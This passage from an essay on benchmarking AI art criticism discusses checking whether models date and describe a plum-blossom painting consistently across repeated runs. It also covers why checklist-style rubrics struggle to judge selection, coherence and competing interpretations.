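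These rates don't carry over to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. People are not perfectly consistent either. In *CARETS* (2022), an earlier test with reworded and altered image questions, people's self-consistency was above 88% on every part, well ahead of the models of the time.

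Critique tests could use the same method with little extra work. A researcher could ask for four critiques of the plum painting in separate conversations and check whether the plant, medium and dynasty are the same in all four. A model that places the painting in the Song dynasty twice and in the Ming dynasty twice can't reliably date it, even if the one critique that was scored had the right dynasty. Agreement on interpretation matters less, because a good critic might write about the brushwork one day and the poem the next.

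### What a list of criteria can't check

True-or-false criteria suit the factual parts of a critique, such as the artist, date, medium and text of an inscription. They also work for symbols with a settled meaning, such as plum blossom for resilience. With more effort, they can check whether a critic supports a claim. For example, "Points to something in the painting that suggests resilience" is a usable criterion if the judge can see the painting and confirm that the detail the critic cites, such as a broken branch, is there.

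Selection is much harder to check this way. A list penalises a critic for leaving something out but not for adding ten extra remarks, so it favours broad critiques like the ones GPT-5.5 wrote of the Reddit photos. Experts could add criteria that deduct points for irrelevant remarks, but they would first have to agree on what is irrelevant, which is the judgement the list was meant to avoid.

The score misses coherence because the judge marks each criterion separately. A critique that combines the empty paper, the brushwork and the flowers into one wintry reading of the painting would get the same score as one that mentions them in three unconnected sentences. A criterion can test for an outright contradiction, such as calling the painting both sparse and lush, but how well the observations form an interpretation is a matter of degree.

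Competing interpretations are the hardest case. If the reference connects the empty paper with winter, a critic who reads it as the solitude of a scholar who has left public life will fail that criterion, even if the painting's inscription strongly supports that reading. The list could accept either reading, but only if its writers had thought of both. PerceptionRubrics avoids this problem by dropping every image when the models describing it disagree. The same rule in a test of interpretation would discard the paintings that critics have the most reason to argue about.
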